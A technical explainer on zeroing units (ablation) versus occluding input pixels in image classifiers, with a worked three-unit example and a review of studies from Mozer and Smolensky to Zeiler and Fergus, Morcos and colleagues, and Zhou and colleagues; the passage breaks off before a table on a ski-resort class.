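# Zeroing a channel to test its importance, and how the test relates to occlusion of input pixels

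## What it means to silence a channel or cover part of an image

Ablation and occlusion are two tests of what a trained neural network relies on. In an ablation, an experimenter switches off one component of the network, usually by setting its output to zero, and measures how far the network's output or performance falls. In an occlusion, the experimenter leaves the network intact, covers part of the input image, and measures the same fall. Researchers often read either result as the "importance" of whatever they removed or covered. These are different kinds of importance, though, and the two results can disagree completely in a network small enough to work out by hand.

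An image network passes a grid of pixel values through a stack of layers to produce a score for each class. The layers between the pixels and the scores are called hidden layers, and they consist of units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by weights learned in training, adds the results and a constant called the bias, and applies a simple function to the sum. This output is the unit's activation. A very common function is the rectified linear function (ReLU), ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves a positive sum unchanged and turns a negative sum into zero. So on any given image, some units output a positive number and others output zero.

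Convolutional networks apply the same small set of weights, called a filter, at every position of the image. The filter's output is a grid of activations, one per position, called a feature map. The filter and its map together form a channel. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) trained a network whose first layer had 96 filters, each spanning 7 by 7 pixels of an image 224 pixels wide. Its last convolutional layer passed on 256 channels, each with a 6 by 6 map. Silencing one of those channels means setting 36 of 9,216 numbers to zero. *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization* (Morcos, Barrett and colleagues, 2018) uses the word "unit" for both a single neuron and an entire feature map, and the test is the same for both.

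### The two tests, and a third quantity

Write $f(x)$ for the number of interest when the network receives image $x$, for instance the score for "dog", and $h_k(x)$ for the activation of unit $k$. The ablation effect of unit $k$ on that image is

$$A_k(x) = f(x) - f(x \text{ with } h_k = 0).$$

The second term comes from a second run of the network on the same image. The layers below unit $k$ compute what they computed before, the experimenter overwrites the activation of $k$ with zero, and the layers above recompute from there. The weights don't change. Morcos and colleagues stress that they clamp the unit's activity to a fixed value "in activation space, rather than weight space". Deleting the unit's incoming weights instead, but leaving its bias, may give the unit the same positive output for every image.

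The occlusion effect of a region $p$ is

$$O_p(x) = f(x) - f(x \text{ with region } p \text{ replaced}).$$

Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square across the image and recorded the classifier's output at each position, which gives a map of where covering the image lowers the score. *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Grün, Rupprecht and colleagues, 2016) classes this as an input-modification method, which treats the network as a black box. Occlusion requires only submitting images and reading the scores, whereas ablation requires access to the inside of the network. Neither definition specifies what should replace the covered pixels or the silenced channel, and grey, blur, zero or an average can give different results.

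Nothing obliges the experimenter to watch only the final score while covering the image. The activation of a hidden unit can serve as well:

$$D_{k,p}(x) = h_k(x) - h_k(x \text{ with region } p \text{ replaced}).$$

$D_{k,p}$ is the change in unit $k$ when region $p$ is covered. Zeiler and Fergus also recorded this, as the total activation of one feature map for each position of the grey square. $D_{k,p}$ measures the effect of a region on a unit, $A_k$ measures the effect of the unit on the output, and $O_p$ measures the effect of the region on the output through any path in the network. Barrett, Morcos and Macke (2018), in *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks*, make a corresponding distinction in neuroscience between which stimulus features a neuron represents and how relevant the neuron is to the overall computation. Answering one of these questions well may not answer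 the other.

A positive effect, as defined above, means that removing a unit or region lowers the score, so the unit or region was raising it. A negative effect means that the unit or region was lowering the score. Some measures discard the sign. In *Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation*, Dai, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2019) applied both tests to networks that control simulated robot arms. For occlusion, they measured the Euclidean distance between the outputs before and after covering a region. This is a sensible choice when the output is a list of numbers for many possible actions, but because a distance is never negative, the resulting map shows only that a region matters, not the direction of its effect.

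### A network with three units

Take an image made of just two patches, $p_1$ and $p_2$, each with the value 0 or 1. Covering a patch sets it to 0. The network has three hidden units:

$$a = \text{ReLU}(p_1), \qquad b = \text{ReLU}(1), \qquad c = \text{ReLU}(p_2 - p_1),$$

and its output is

$$f = 2a + 3b - 4c.$$

Unit $a$ copies the first patch. Unit $b$ receives only a bias of 1, so it outputs 1 whatever the image contains. Unit $c$ activates only when the second patch is bright and the first is dark, and it strongly lowers the output when it does.

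Now let both patches be bright. Then $a = 1$, $b = 1$ and $c = \text{ReLU}(1 - 1) = 0$, so $f = 2 + 3 - 0 = 5$. Zeroing $a$ lowers $f$ by 2, to 3, and zeroing $b$ lowers it by 3, to 2. Zeroing $c$ changes nothing because $c$ is already 0. An experimenter with only these three numbers would rank $b$ first and conclude that $c$ could be removed.

Covering the patches gives very different results. With $p_1$ covered, the image becomes (0, 1). Unit $a$ drops to 0, unit $b$ stays at 1, and unit $c$ rises to $\text{ReLU}(1 - 0) = 1$. The output is $0 + 3 - 4 = -1$, which is 6 lower than with the full image. With $p_2$ covered, the image is (1, 0) and the sum inside $c$ is $-1$, so $c$ remains at 0 and the output stays at 5.

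Of the 6 points lost when $p_1$ disappears, 2 come from $a$ switching off and 4 from $c$ switching on, even though $c$ had looked useless. Unit $b$ has the largest ablation effect but contributes nothing to this loss, because its value does not depend on any pixel.

The same arithmetic for all four possible images gives this table.

| Image $(p_1, p_2)$ | $a$ | $b$ | $c$ | $f$ | $A_a$ | $A_b$ | $A_c$ | $O_{p_1}$ | $O_{p_2}$ |
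|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 3 | −4 | 0 | −4 |
| (0, 0) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Occlusion can mislead too, as ablation can. On the image (1, 1), covering $p_2$ does not change the output, yet $p_2$ is the patch that drives $c$ once $p_1$ is covered. The bright first patch suppresses $c$, so occluding $p_2$ alone misses this, much as ablating $c$ alone does. Covering both patches lowers the output from 5 to 3, a drop of 2, which is smaller than the drop from covering $p_1$ alone. The effect of covering a region depends on what remains visible elsewhere, so the effects of covering separate regions need not add up to the effect of covering them all.

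### Why the two tests disagree

The example has one hidden layer, and its output is a plain weighted sum of the hidden activations (a "linear readout"). For any network of that form the relation between the tests is exact. Let $v_k$ be the weight on unit $k$ in the readout and $v_0$ a constant:

$$f(x) = v_0 + \sum_k v_k h_k(x).$$

Setting $h_k$ to zero deletes one term from the sum and leaves the others as they were, so

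$$A_k(x) = v_k h_k(x).$$

Shultz and Elman (1993) used this product in *Analyzing Cross-Connected Networks*. Extending Sanger's earlier contribution analysis, they defined a unit's "contribution" as an output weight times the activation that feeds it. Modellers of reading aloud have used contributions of this kind to predict how damage would impair a network, in order to study the mechanisms of acquired dyslexia.

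Covering a region, by contrast, may change every hidden activation at once. Subtracting the output for the covered image from the output for the whole one gives

$$O_p(x) = \sum_k v_k \big[h_k(x) - h_k(x \text{ with } p \text{ replaced})\big] = \sum_k v_k D_{k,p}(x).$$

The two tests disagree because the ablation effect depends on the level of a unit's activation, measured from zero, while the occlusion effect depends on the difference in activation between two images. Unit $b$ has a high activation that is the same in both images. Unit $c$ has an activation of zero on the image (1, 1), but the difference between the images is $0 - 1 = -1$, which multiplied by its weight of $-4$ gives a loss of 4 points. The two effects are equal only for unit $a$, because covering $p_1$ happens to reduce its activation to zero, the value that ablation imposes.

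The second formula can also be written using only ablation effects. Since $v_k h_k$ is the ablation effect of unit $k$, $O_p(x)$ equals the total drop in the units' ablation effects from the whole image to the covered one. When $p_1$ is removed from (1, 1), the effect of $a$ goes from 2 to 0, that of $b$ stays at 3, and that of $c$ goes from 0 to $-4$, so the drops are 2, 0 and 4. Ablation can therefore recover the occlusion result in this kind of network, but the experimenter has to run it on both images, whereas the usual practice is to run it only on the intact one.

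Not all of this carries over to a deep network. If the output of the example passes through one more ReLU, negative results become zero. On the image (1, 1) the output is still 5, but with $p_1$ covered it is now 0 instead of $-1$. Covering $p_1$ therefore lowers the output by 5, while the unit-by-unit terms still sum to 6. The problem is worse with many layers, because zeroing an early unit changes the sums inside later units and may switch some of them on or off, so there is no fixed $v_k$ to multiply by. At any depth, though, zeroing a unit has no effect on an image where its activation is already zero. An ablation effect of zero for a silent unit is therefore true by construction, and it doesn't show what that unit would do on a different image.

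### One image or many, score or accuracy

Each effect so far is for a single image. To judge a unit in general, experimenters usually repeat the measurement over a test set and average the results. If the four images in the table are equally common, zeroing $a$ lowers the output by 1 on average, zeroing $b$ lowers it by 3, and zeroing $c$ raises it by 1. Zeroing $c$ has no effect on three of the images and raises the output by 4 on the other. A unit that acts rarely and strongly can therefore have the same average size of effect as one that acts often and mildly, and effects with different signs on different images can cancel out.

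The choice of what to average matters just as much. Many studies report accuracy, the share of images that the network classifies correctly, instead of the score. Suppose the example network answers "yes" whenever $f$ is above 1, and the intact network's answers (yes, yes, no, yes, in the order of the table) are all correct. Zeroing $a$ gives outputs of 3, 3, −1 and 3, so accuracy stays at 100% even though the score fell by 2 on half of the images. Zeroing $b$ gives 2, 2, −4 and 0, which flips the last answer. Zeroing $c$ gives 5, 5, 3 and 3, which flips the third. Each flip lowers accuracy to 75%, so zeroing $b$ and zeroing $c$ have the same effect on accuracy despite very different effects on the average score.

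Accuracy changes only when the network's predicted class changes for some image. If the correct class leads by a wide margin, an ablation can lower its score considerably without changing the prediction, so a small drop in accuracy is weaker evidence of irrelevance than it seems. Morcos and colleagues measured accuracy when they removed increasing numbers of units together, but they used the loss on test images (a graded penalty for wrong or unconfident answers) to test how much individual units mattered. Dai and colleagues describe unit ablation first as a test of performance and then, more generally, as a search for large changes in the output. Comparing results across papers therefore requires knowing whether each experiment measured accuracy, loss or some other change in the output.

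### Where zeroing came from

In neuroscience, ablation means silencing neurons and observing what the rest of the system can still do. Barrett and colleagues note that silencing a single neuron in a living brain is technically difficult. It is easy in an artificial network, where the experimenter can set any unit's output to zero and read all the others.

The researchers who first did this systematically, in the late 1980s, mostly wanted smaller networks. Sietsma and Dow proposed in 1988 to train a network larger than the problem requires and then prune it. The designer inspects the trained network for units that have the same output for every training pattern. Such a unit takes no part in the solution, and the designer can delete it after adjusting the thresholds of the units above it to make up for the missing constant. Unit $b$ in the example is such a unit, so this rule would remove it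 first, even though zero ablation ranks it highest. If the designer deletes $b$ and adds 3 to the output, the network computes the same function as before.

Mozer and Smolensky, in *Skeletonization*, a paper from 1989, replaced inspection with a number. They defined the relevance of a unit as the network's error on the training set without the unit, minus the error with it. (The order of subtraction is the reverse of that in $A_k$, because a useful unit raises the score and lowers the error.) To express removal they attached a gate $\alpha_i$ to each unit $i$ and multiplied the unit's outgoing activity by it. At $\alpha_i = 1$ the unit behaves normally, and at $\alpha_i = 0$ it has no influence on the rest of the network. The relevance is then

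$$\rho_i = E_{\alpha_i = 0} - E_{\alpha_i = 1},$$

which is zero ablation, averaged or summed over a data set, in all but name.

They had considered a simpler measure, the size of a unit's outgoing weights, and rejected it. Large weights may cancel one another in later layers, or feed units so close to their maximum that more input hardly changes their output. The unit may also be nearly constant, like unit $b$, in which case a bias could replace it. Oddly, the gate does not really handle this last case either, because closing it removes the constant without adding a bias, so the error can jump. Their full procedure retrained the network before each new cut, which allowed the remaining biases to absorb the difference.

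Computing $\rho_i$ directly takes a pass through the whole training set for every unit. Mozer and Smolensky therefore estimated it from the slope of the error with respect to the gate at $\alpha_i = 1$, which they computed with a procedure much like ordinary backpropagation. The estimate was sensitive to the error function. In one task with four binary inputs, the output had to be on when inputs A and B were both on (the rule) or when all four inputs were off (the exception). One hidden unit learned the rule and another the exception. With error measured as the absolute distance from the target, mean relevance over 100 runs was 1.49 for the rule unit and 0.17 for the exception unit. This order is sensible, since Mozer and Smolensky credit the rule unit with fifteen of the sixteen cases. With squared error, the order flipped, with 0.029 for the rule unit and 0.033 for the exception unit. The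 slope of a squared error shrinks towards zero as the output nears its target, and training always learned the exception last, so the one case with the largest remaining error dominated the sum. The flip is also partly due to the approximation, since the slope at $\alpha_i = 1$ only estimates the effect of removing the unit.

Segee (1991) describes zeroing as a simulated fault. The experiment trained small networks to output the sine of their input, with and without Mozer and Smolensky's pruning, from identical starting weights, and then zeroed each weight in turn. The unpruned networks had considerably more free parameters but tolerated the damage no better, though this may not hold for networks of other sizes or for other tasks.

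Mozer and Smolensky put gates on the input units as well as the hidden ones, so the same formula measured what the network lost when part of its input was removed. This is occlusion applied to inputs other than pixels. In their simplest demonstration, a network had four inputs whose correlations with the correct answer were 1.0, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.0. The first input was enough to solve the task, and the formula gave it a relevance of 5.36 and the others negligible relevance. The trained weights instead followed the correlations, at 3.15, 1.23, 0.83 and −0.01, which wrongly suggested that the network also needed the second and third inputs. In a harder task, sorting drawings of trains by seven features, repeatedly removing the least relevant input left a minimal sufficient pair of features in all 100 runs, whereas random removal would succeed 9.5% of the time. The inputs in the four-input demonstration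 took the values −1 and 1, so a closed gate fed the network a 0, which had not appeared in any training pattern.

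## Finding what drives a unit by covering the image: Zeiler and Fergus, 2013

A classifier that correctly labels a photograph "dog" may be responding to the dog, or to the grass and toys that often surround dogs in its training images. Zeiler and Fergus ran their occlusion experiment to tell these cases apart. They trained an eight-layer network on the 1.3 million photographs of ImageNet, which are divided into 1,000 classes. The first five layers are convolutional, and the fifth produces 256 feature maps. The next two layers have 4,096 units each, and every unit receives input from the whole layer below. The final layer outputs a probability for each class.

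For each photograph, they ran the network on the intact image and noted which layer-5 feature map responded most strongly. They then slid the grey square across the image, ran the network again at each position, and recorded the total activation of that feature map, the probability of the correct class, and the most probable class. Plotting each quantity against the position of the square gives three maps per photograph. The first corresponds to $D_{k,p}$, the effect of a region on a unit, and the second to $O_p$, the effect of a region on the output, although they plotted the remaining activation and probability rather than the decreases. Neither the 2013 nor the 2014 version of the paper gives the size of the square or the step length.

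Zeiler and Fergus also used the unit's map to check their "deconvnet", which runs a feature map's activation backwards through the layers to produce a picture of the pattern that caused it. The deconvnet sets every other activation in the layer to zero, but this isn't an ablation, because the zeroing applies only to the backward pass and doesn't measure what the classifier loses. If the picture is right, covering that pattern in the photograph should lower the feature map's activation, and in their examples it did.

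### The three photographs

One photograph shows a Pomeranian and a tennis ball. The strongest feature map responded to the dog's face. Covering the face lowered both that map's activation and the probability of "Pomeranian", and the most probable class became "tennis ball" when the ball was still visible.

In the other two photographs, the strongest feature map and the probability of the correct class depended on different parts of the image. In the second, labelled "car wheel", the strongest feature map responded to the text on the car, but the class probability was most sensitive to the wheel. The third shows several objects and is labelled "Afghan hound". Its strongest feature map responded to faces, while the class probability depended on the dog. The network also gave the correct class a much lower probability in this photograph, with a colour scale that ends at about 0.25. Moving the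 square changed the most probable class among ten labels, including "mortarboard" and "ice lolly".

Zeiler and Fergus concluded that the network locates objects and does not just use the surrounding scene. The three class maps support this for these photographs, but three examples are too few to establish how often it holds. The examples do show that the most active unit may not reliably indicate what the class score depends on.

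### Why the two maps can differ

Zeiler and Fergus explain the Afghan hound example by saying that the classifier "uses multiple feature maps". They chose which map to plot by how strongly it responded, and a map can respond strongly without having much influence on the class in question.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a "text" channel has an activation of 10 and a weight of 0.1 on the score for "car wheel", while a "wheel" channel has an activation of 4 and a weight of 2. Covering the text switches off the text channel and lowers the class score by 1. Covering the wheel leaves the text channel at 10 but lowers the class score by 8. The text channel's occlusion map therefore has its only hot spot on the text, while the class map has its main hot spot on the wheel, and both maps are correct. The real network has two more layers in place of these single weights, but choosing the channel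 with the strongest activation can still pick one that has little effect on the class score.

There is a further complication, which is that Zeiler and Fergus recorded a probability. The final layer computes the probability of class $c$ from the scores $s_j$ of all the classes:

$$P_c = \frac{e^{s_c}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}.$$

This falls if the score for $c$ falls, but also if the score for a competing class rises. The competing labels for the car photograph were "racer", "cab" and "police van". Text on a car could plausibly raise the scores for all three, so covering it might lower those scores and even favor "car wheel", though Zeiler and Fergus did not test this. *Grad-CAM* (2016), which introduces a different way of making class maps, includes occlusion maps for "tiger cat" in which covering some regions did raise the score, possibly because those regions contained evidence for other classes.

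### Masking the same part of five dogs

The 2013 version also contains an experiment that records a whole layer instead of one feature map. Zeiler and Fergus wanted to know whether the network treats, say, the left eye of one dog as corresponding to the left eye of another, although nothing in its design tells it to. They took five random photographs of dogs facing the camera and masked the same part of the face in each. For image $i$ and layer $l$, let $x_i^l$ be the list of activations for the original and $\tilde{x}_i^l$ the list for the masked image. The change is

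$$\epsilon_i^l = x_i^l - \tilde{x}_i^l.$$

They kept only the sign of each entry and counted the entries in which two dogs disagreed (the Hamming distance $\mathcal{H}$), over all pairs of dogs:

$$\Delta_l = \sum_{i \neq j} \mathcal{H}\big(\text{sign}(\epsilon_i^l), \text{sign}(\epsilon_j^l)\big).$$

A low value means that masking this part changes the same activations in the same direction in every dog image. The published values seem to be averages per activation, so 0.067 would mean that about 7 in 100 signs differ.

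| Masked part | Layer 5 | Layer 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Right eye | 0.067 ± 0.007 | 0.069 ± 0.015 |
| Left eye | 0.069 ± 0.007 | 0.068 ± 0.013 |
| Nose | 0.079 ± 0.017 | 0.069 ± 0.011 |
| Random part | 0.107 ± 0.017 | 0.073 ± 0.014 |

At layer 5, masking an eye has a more consistent effect than masking random parts of the dog. The result for the nose is weaker, since its range overlaps with the range for random parts. At layer 7 the difference almost disappears. Zeiler and Fergus suggest that this may be because the upper layers distinguish between breeds.

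However, a mask that changes few activations can get a low score even if those changes are inconsistent across the dogs. This is because many activations after a ReLU are zero both with and without the mask in every dog, and the measure counts the lack of change as agreement. The number of activations that each mask changed would help to rule this out, but the paper doesn't report it. With only five dogs, the test is suggestive at best, and Zeiler and Fergus left it out of the 2014 version.

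### Measuring the region a unit responds to

The layers of a convolutional network determine which pixels can affect a given unit. These pixels form the unit's theoretical receptive field, which is larger in deeper layers. In *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014) used occlusion to measure how much of this field actually affects the unit. They compared two networks with the same architecture, one trained on ImageNet's objects and the other on 2.4 million images of 205 kinds of scene, such as bedrooms and art galleries.

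From 200,000 images, Zhou and colleagues selected those that activated each unit most. They covered each image with a patch of 11 by 11 pixels, moved in steps of 3 pixels, to make about 5,000 covered copies per image. The patch contained random pixel values because, as Grün and colleagues explain, a plain square may introduce edges that the network responds to. Zhou and colleagues recorded how much the unit's activation changed for each copy, centred each image's map of these changes on the place where the unit had been most active, and averaged the maps.

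The table gives the side length of each receptive field in pixels, assuming the field is square. "Pool" marks a layer's output after pooling, which keeps only the largest activation in each small neighbourhood.

| Layer | Theoretical | Measured, scene network | Measured, object network |
|---|---|---|---|
| pool1 | 19 | 17.8 ± 1.6 | 17.9 ± 1.6 |
| pool2 | 67 | 37.4 ± 5.9 | 36.7 ± 5.4 |
| conv3 | 99 | 52.1 ± 10.6 | 51.1 ± 9.9 |
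| conv4 | 131 | 60.0 ± 13.7 | 60.4 ± 16.0 |
| pool5 | 195 | 72.0 ± 20.0 | 70.3 ± 21.6 |

The measured and theoretical sizes nearly match in the first layer, but by pool5 the measured region covers only about 14% of the theoretical area. The sizes hardly differ between the two networks in any layer, so they seem to depend more on the architecture than on the training images. Averaging probably makes the regions look somewhat neater than they are, since it tends to weaken context that appears in a different place in each image.

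Researchers still use variants of this procedure. *Interpreting V1 Population Activity via Image-Neural Latent Representation Alignment* (2026) replaces the hard-edged patch with a soft-edged spot that fades the pixels towards their local average.

Centring the maps makes sense only if the pixels that drive a unit lie around the place where it is active. That's a safe assumption in a convolutional network but not in a vision transformer, where every image patch can exchange information with every other. Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, studied features that a second network had extracted from a transformer's activations. One feature, which they labelled "Despair", was most active on a patch of background floor, but its activation depended on a pile of spilled pills elsewhere in the image. They found this by tracing relevance backwards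 through the network, not by occlusion. They then tested the method by adding patches to a blank image. Across their test images, the patches that the tracing ranked highest restored a feature's activation better than the patches where it was most active. In layer 22, they judged by eye that about 14% of the 100 features they inspected had this kind of mismatch.

### Patch size and stride

The size of the hot region in an occlusion map depends on the patch as well as the object. A patch $p$ pixels wide overlaps an object $w$ pixels wide at $w + p - 1$ positions along each axis. If any overlap lowers the score, the hot region is that wide, so a 53-pixel patch can turn a 19-pixel object into a 71-pixel spot. Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *SAM*, placed a 19-pixel tennis ball on a black background and found that the hot region grew with the patch, beyond the size of the ball. When they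 enlarged the ball to 84 pixels, patches of 5, 17 and 29 pixels all gave blank maps because too much of the ball remained visible. These maps were blank even though the ball was the only object in the image, so a blank map is weak evidence that a region doesn't matter.

On ordinary photographs, Bansal and colleagues found that maps made with a 29-pixel patch differed greatly from those made with patches of other sizes between 5 and 53 pixels. Changing the size of a 53-pixel patch by one pixel barely altered the map, but a score for how well the map located the object still varied by about 10% of its average.

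The best mask size depends on the purpose. *Grad-CAM* tried masks from 10 to 90 pixels wide and chose 35 as a compromise between sharpness and smoothness. *A New Method to Visualize Deep Neural Networks* (2016), which replaces pixels with sampled values instead of grey, found that removing single pixels highlighted an object's outlines, but removing larger patches showed more clearly which parts counted for or against the class.

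The stride, which is the distance the patch moves between measurements, sets how many measurements there are. On an image $D$ pixels wide, a patch of width $p$ and stride $s$ that stays inside the image has

$$\left\lfloor \frac{D - p}{s} \right\rfloor + 1$$

positions along each axis. With a 29-pixel patch and a stride of 3 on a 224-pixel image, the settings in *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (2019), this gives 66 positions, or 4,356 runs of the network for one map. A stride of 1 would take 38,416. That paper enlarges the 66 by 66 map to the size of the image, so much of the smoothness in the final picture is interpolation. Reducing the stride adds measurements but doesn't remove the blur that comes from the patch's width. If the stride is larger than the patch, some pixels stay visible in every run, which is why *Canonical Saliency Maps*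 (2021), a study of face-recognition models, reduces the stride along with the patch.

### Units with no hot spot

Covering even a well-chosen patch can fail to reveal a unit's dependence on the image when the evidence is spread out. For example, if an image is divided into 49 squares, two units could each have an activation of 4.9, with the first receiving all of it from one square and the second receiving 0.1 from every square. Covering the right square reduces the first unit's activation to zero, whereas covering any one square lowers the second's by only 2%. The occlusion map therefore has a hot spot only for the first unit, even though both depend entirely on the image. If the software stretches the colour scale to fit each map, tiny fluctuations in the second unit's map can look like structure.

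One of Zeiler and Fergus's layer-5 feature maps may be of this kind, because its visualisations pick out the grass in the background, which can fill much of a photograph. At the level of the output, *Canonical Saliency Maps* found that the cues for a person's age were spread over the whole face.

A map can also be blank when either of two regions is enough to activate a unit, because covering one leaves the other visible. As in the two-patch example, the result depends on what remains visible. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that occlusion measures only what a patch adds to an otherwise complete image.

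*How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) used images that strongly activated channels of InceptionV1, an image classifier, and compared two positions for a 90-pixel patch: the one that lowered the channel's average activation most and the one that lowered it least. The difference in activation between the two positions, relative to the activation on the intact image, varied widely. People were also poor at judging which position had the smaller effect. They were right 60% of the time without help and about 67% of the time with pictures of what excites the channel, compared with 50% by chance.

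A procedure that reports only the strongest position hides how the score varies across the other positions. *Vocabulary Aligned Explanations for Computer Vision Models* (2026) blacks out the squares of a grid one at a time and highlights the one whose removal leaves a concept's score lowest. This rule highlights a square even when the scores are almost equal, because one of them is always lowest.

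### Whether the network uses the unit

Even a sharp and reliable occlusion map shows only that certain pixels change a unit, not that the unit changes anything else. For example, we can add a fourth unit, $d = \text{ReLU}(p_1 + p_2)$, with an output weight of 0 to the three-unit network of the previous section. On the image (1, 1), its activation is 2, and covering either patch halves it. But setting the activation to zero doesn't change the output for any image.

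Zhou and colleagues gathered indirect evidence on this question in two ways. They removed segments from scene images for as long as the network still classified the images correctly, and the bed remained in 87% of the bedrooms. They also asked people to label what the pool5 units of the scene network responded to, and found 15 units for buildings, six for lamps and nine for people. The number of units for a type of object correlated at 0.84 with the number of scene categories for which that object was the most informative. This makes it likely that the network uses many of these units, but it isn't a test of any single unit. Of the 256 units, 115 detected no object. They suggest that these units may reflect incomplete learning or represent textures or parts. An occlusion map of such a unit can't show whether the classifier needs it.

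The "ablation study" in Zeiler and Fergus's paper removes whole layers and trains each smaller network from scratch. Removing layer 7 from their copy of an earlier network raised the top-five error only from 18.1% to 18.4% (an answer counts as wrong when the correct class is not among the network's top five). This shows that a network can learn to classify almost as well without the layer, but it doesn't show that the original trained network made no use of it.

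*From Activation to Intervention* (2026) argues that an explanation of a visual feature should include both the images that activate it and what happens when an experimenter changes the feature itself. For the car photograph, the experimenter would set the text-following feature map to zero and check whether the probability of "car wheel" changed, which takes one extra run of the network.

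## Zeroing units in image classifiers: overall accuracy against accuracy by class

In 2018 two groups zeroed units in image classifiers one at a time and measured the effect over whole test sets. They drew almost opposite conclusions about units that respond mainly to one class or object. Morcos and colleagues found that class-selective units matter no more than others, and warned that methods built on studying such units "may be misleading". Zhou, Sun and colleagues replied in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* that zeroing one unit can badly damage the recognition of particular classes. The two sets of measurements are compatible, as Zhou, Sun and colleagues argue. Much of the dispute comes from averaging accuracy over all classes, and some from which layers the units are in.

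### Selectivity and the cost of removal

Morcos and colleagues tested three networks: a fully connected one trained on MNIST (handwritten digits), an 11-layer convolutional one trained on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes), and a 50-layer one trained on ImageNet. For each unit they averaged the activation over the test images of each class and computed

$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{max} - \mu_{-max}}{\mu_{max} + \mu_{-max}},$$

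where $\mu_{max}$ is the mean activation for the class that excites the unit most and $\mu_{-max}$ is the mean across all the other classes. The index is 0 if the unit is equally active for every class and 1 if it is active for only one.

A unit with a low index can still carry a lot of information. Suppose a unit has a mean activation of 1 for five of ten classes and 0 for the other five. Then $\mu_{-max}$ is 4/9 and the index is only 0.38, although the unit divides the classes perfectly into two halves. Morcos and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and repeated the analysis with mutual information, which also reflects information about several classes. The results were broadly similar.

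They then zeroed each unit, which did less damage than setting it to its mean activation, and compared the unit's selectivity with the effect on the test loss. Spearman's correlation, which compares two rankings and runs from −1 to 1, was 0.095 on MNIST, so selectivity was almost unrelated to the effect on loss. On CIFAR-10 it was −0.428, so removing more selective feature maps tended to do less damage. In the ImageNet network, removing highly selective feature maps did no more damage than removing others.

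The correlation of −0.428 pools all the layers, which makes it hard to interpret. Selectivity rises with depth in these networks, and ablations in early layers do more damage. Those two facts would produce a negative correlation even if selectivity made no difference within any layer. When Morcos and colleagues calculated the correlation layer by layer, early layers accounted for most of the negative relationship, and later layers, where researchers usually find units for beds or dog heads, showed no relationship.

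### Removing units until the network fails

Morcos and colleagues also zeroed growing numbers of units in random order, to test how much a whole network relies on individual units. They shuffled the labels of some or all of the training images, so the labels followed no pattern and the network had to memorise those images. All the networks started near 100% accuracy on their training images and ended at chance once every unit in the tested layers was zeroed. The memorising networks lost accuracy after fewer units were zeroed, although networks with more shuffled labels did not always lose it sooner than those with fewer.

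They suggest that memorising takes up more of a network's capacity than learning a pattern does, so a randomly chosen unit is more likely to be in use. The effect also appeared without shuffled labels. Among 200 networks trained on the true CIFAR-10 labels, the five that performed best on new images withstood ablation better than the five that performed worst. Across 96 training settings, with two networks for each, the area under the ablation curve had a rank correlation of 0.914 with test accuracy.

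Testing at a single ablation level can hide differences in robustness between networks. When MNIST networks were trained with dropout, which silences a random fraction of units at each training step, both memorising and non-memorising networks kept nearly all their accuracy until the fraction of zeroed units reached the dropout fraction. Beyond that, the memorising networks lost accuracy much faster. An experimenter who stopped at 10% of the units could have judged the two kinds equally robust.

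These curves describe whole networks and don't identify which units matter, because the units were removed in random order. A network can be robust to the loss of most units and still rely on a few of them for some classes.

### How averaging hides a selective unit

A unit with a selectivity of exactly 1 is active only on images of one class, so zeroing it can affect only those images. If a test set has $C$ equally common classes, overall accuracy can fall by at most $1/C$, even if the network then gets every image of that class wrong. This limit is 10 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 0.1 points on ImageNet.

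A unit that is active for all classes has no such ceiling, so overall accuracy has a built-in bias towards unselective units. Test loss, which Morcos and colleagues used, can rise without limit on a single image, but the average still includes images from all the other classes, where the loss does not change. Real units rarely reach a selectivity of 1, so the ceiling is looser in practice, but the bias remains.

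Zhou and colleagues measured accuracy for each class separately. Most of their analysis uses AlexNet, a network with five convolutional layers, trained on photographs of 365 kinds of scene. They removed a unit by setting its incoming weights and its bias to zero, which in AlexNet makes it output zero for every image. Removing a unit in the fifth layer that responded to beds lowered overall accuracy from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 points for "youth hostel" and by 15 for "bedroom".

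Every class has the same number of test images, so overall accuracy is the plain average of the class accuracies. The two losses add up to 38 points, which divided by 365 is about 0.1 points, or roughly half of the overall drop. Averaging over 365 classes is enough to explain most of the small overall effect. Later papers sometimes attribute it to compensating gains in other classes, but Zhou and colleagues describe the gains they saw as slight and limited to a few classes.

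For more than half of the units in the fifth layer, zeroing the unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points. Zeroing a unit for waterfalls lowered accuracy on the class "waterfall" by 50 points. No unit lowered overall accuracy by as much as 1 point when zeroed. Zeroing more selective units did less damage to overall accuracy, much as Morcos and colleagues had found, but more damage to the class each unit affected most. The sum of the absolute values of a unit's weights, a common guide for pruning, predicted both kinds of damage.

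Removing groups of units had larger effects. For each class, Zhou and colleagues repeatedly removed whichever unit lowered that class's accuracy most. Removing five units this way lowered the class's accuracy by about 28 points on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40, while removing random sets of units had a negligible effect. They don't mention using separate images to choose the units and to measure the drop in accuracy, so these figures are probably somewhat too high.

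### Four units and a ski resort

Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, did separate the two steps, ranking units by their effect on training images and measuring the drop in accuracy on validation images. They used VGG-16, also trained on 365 kinds of scene, and zeroed units in the last of its 13 convolutional layers, which has 512 units. They tested each class as a two-way question, such as "ski resort or not", balanced so that chance accuracy is 50%.

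The four units with the largest individual effects on "ski resort" responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees. The table compares the two-way question with ordinary classification among all 365 scenes.

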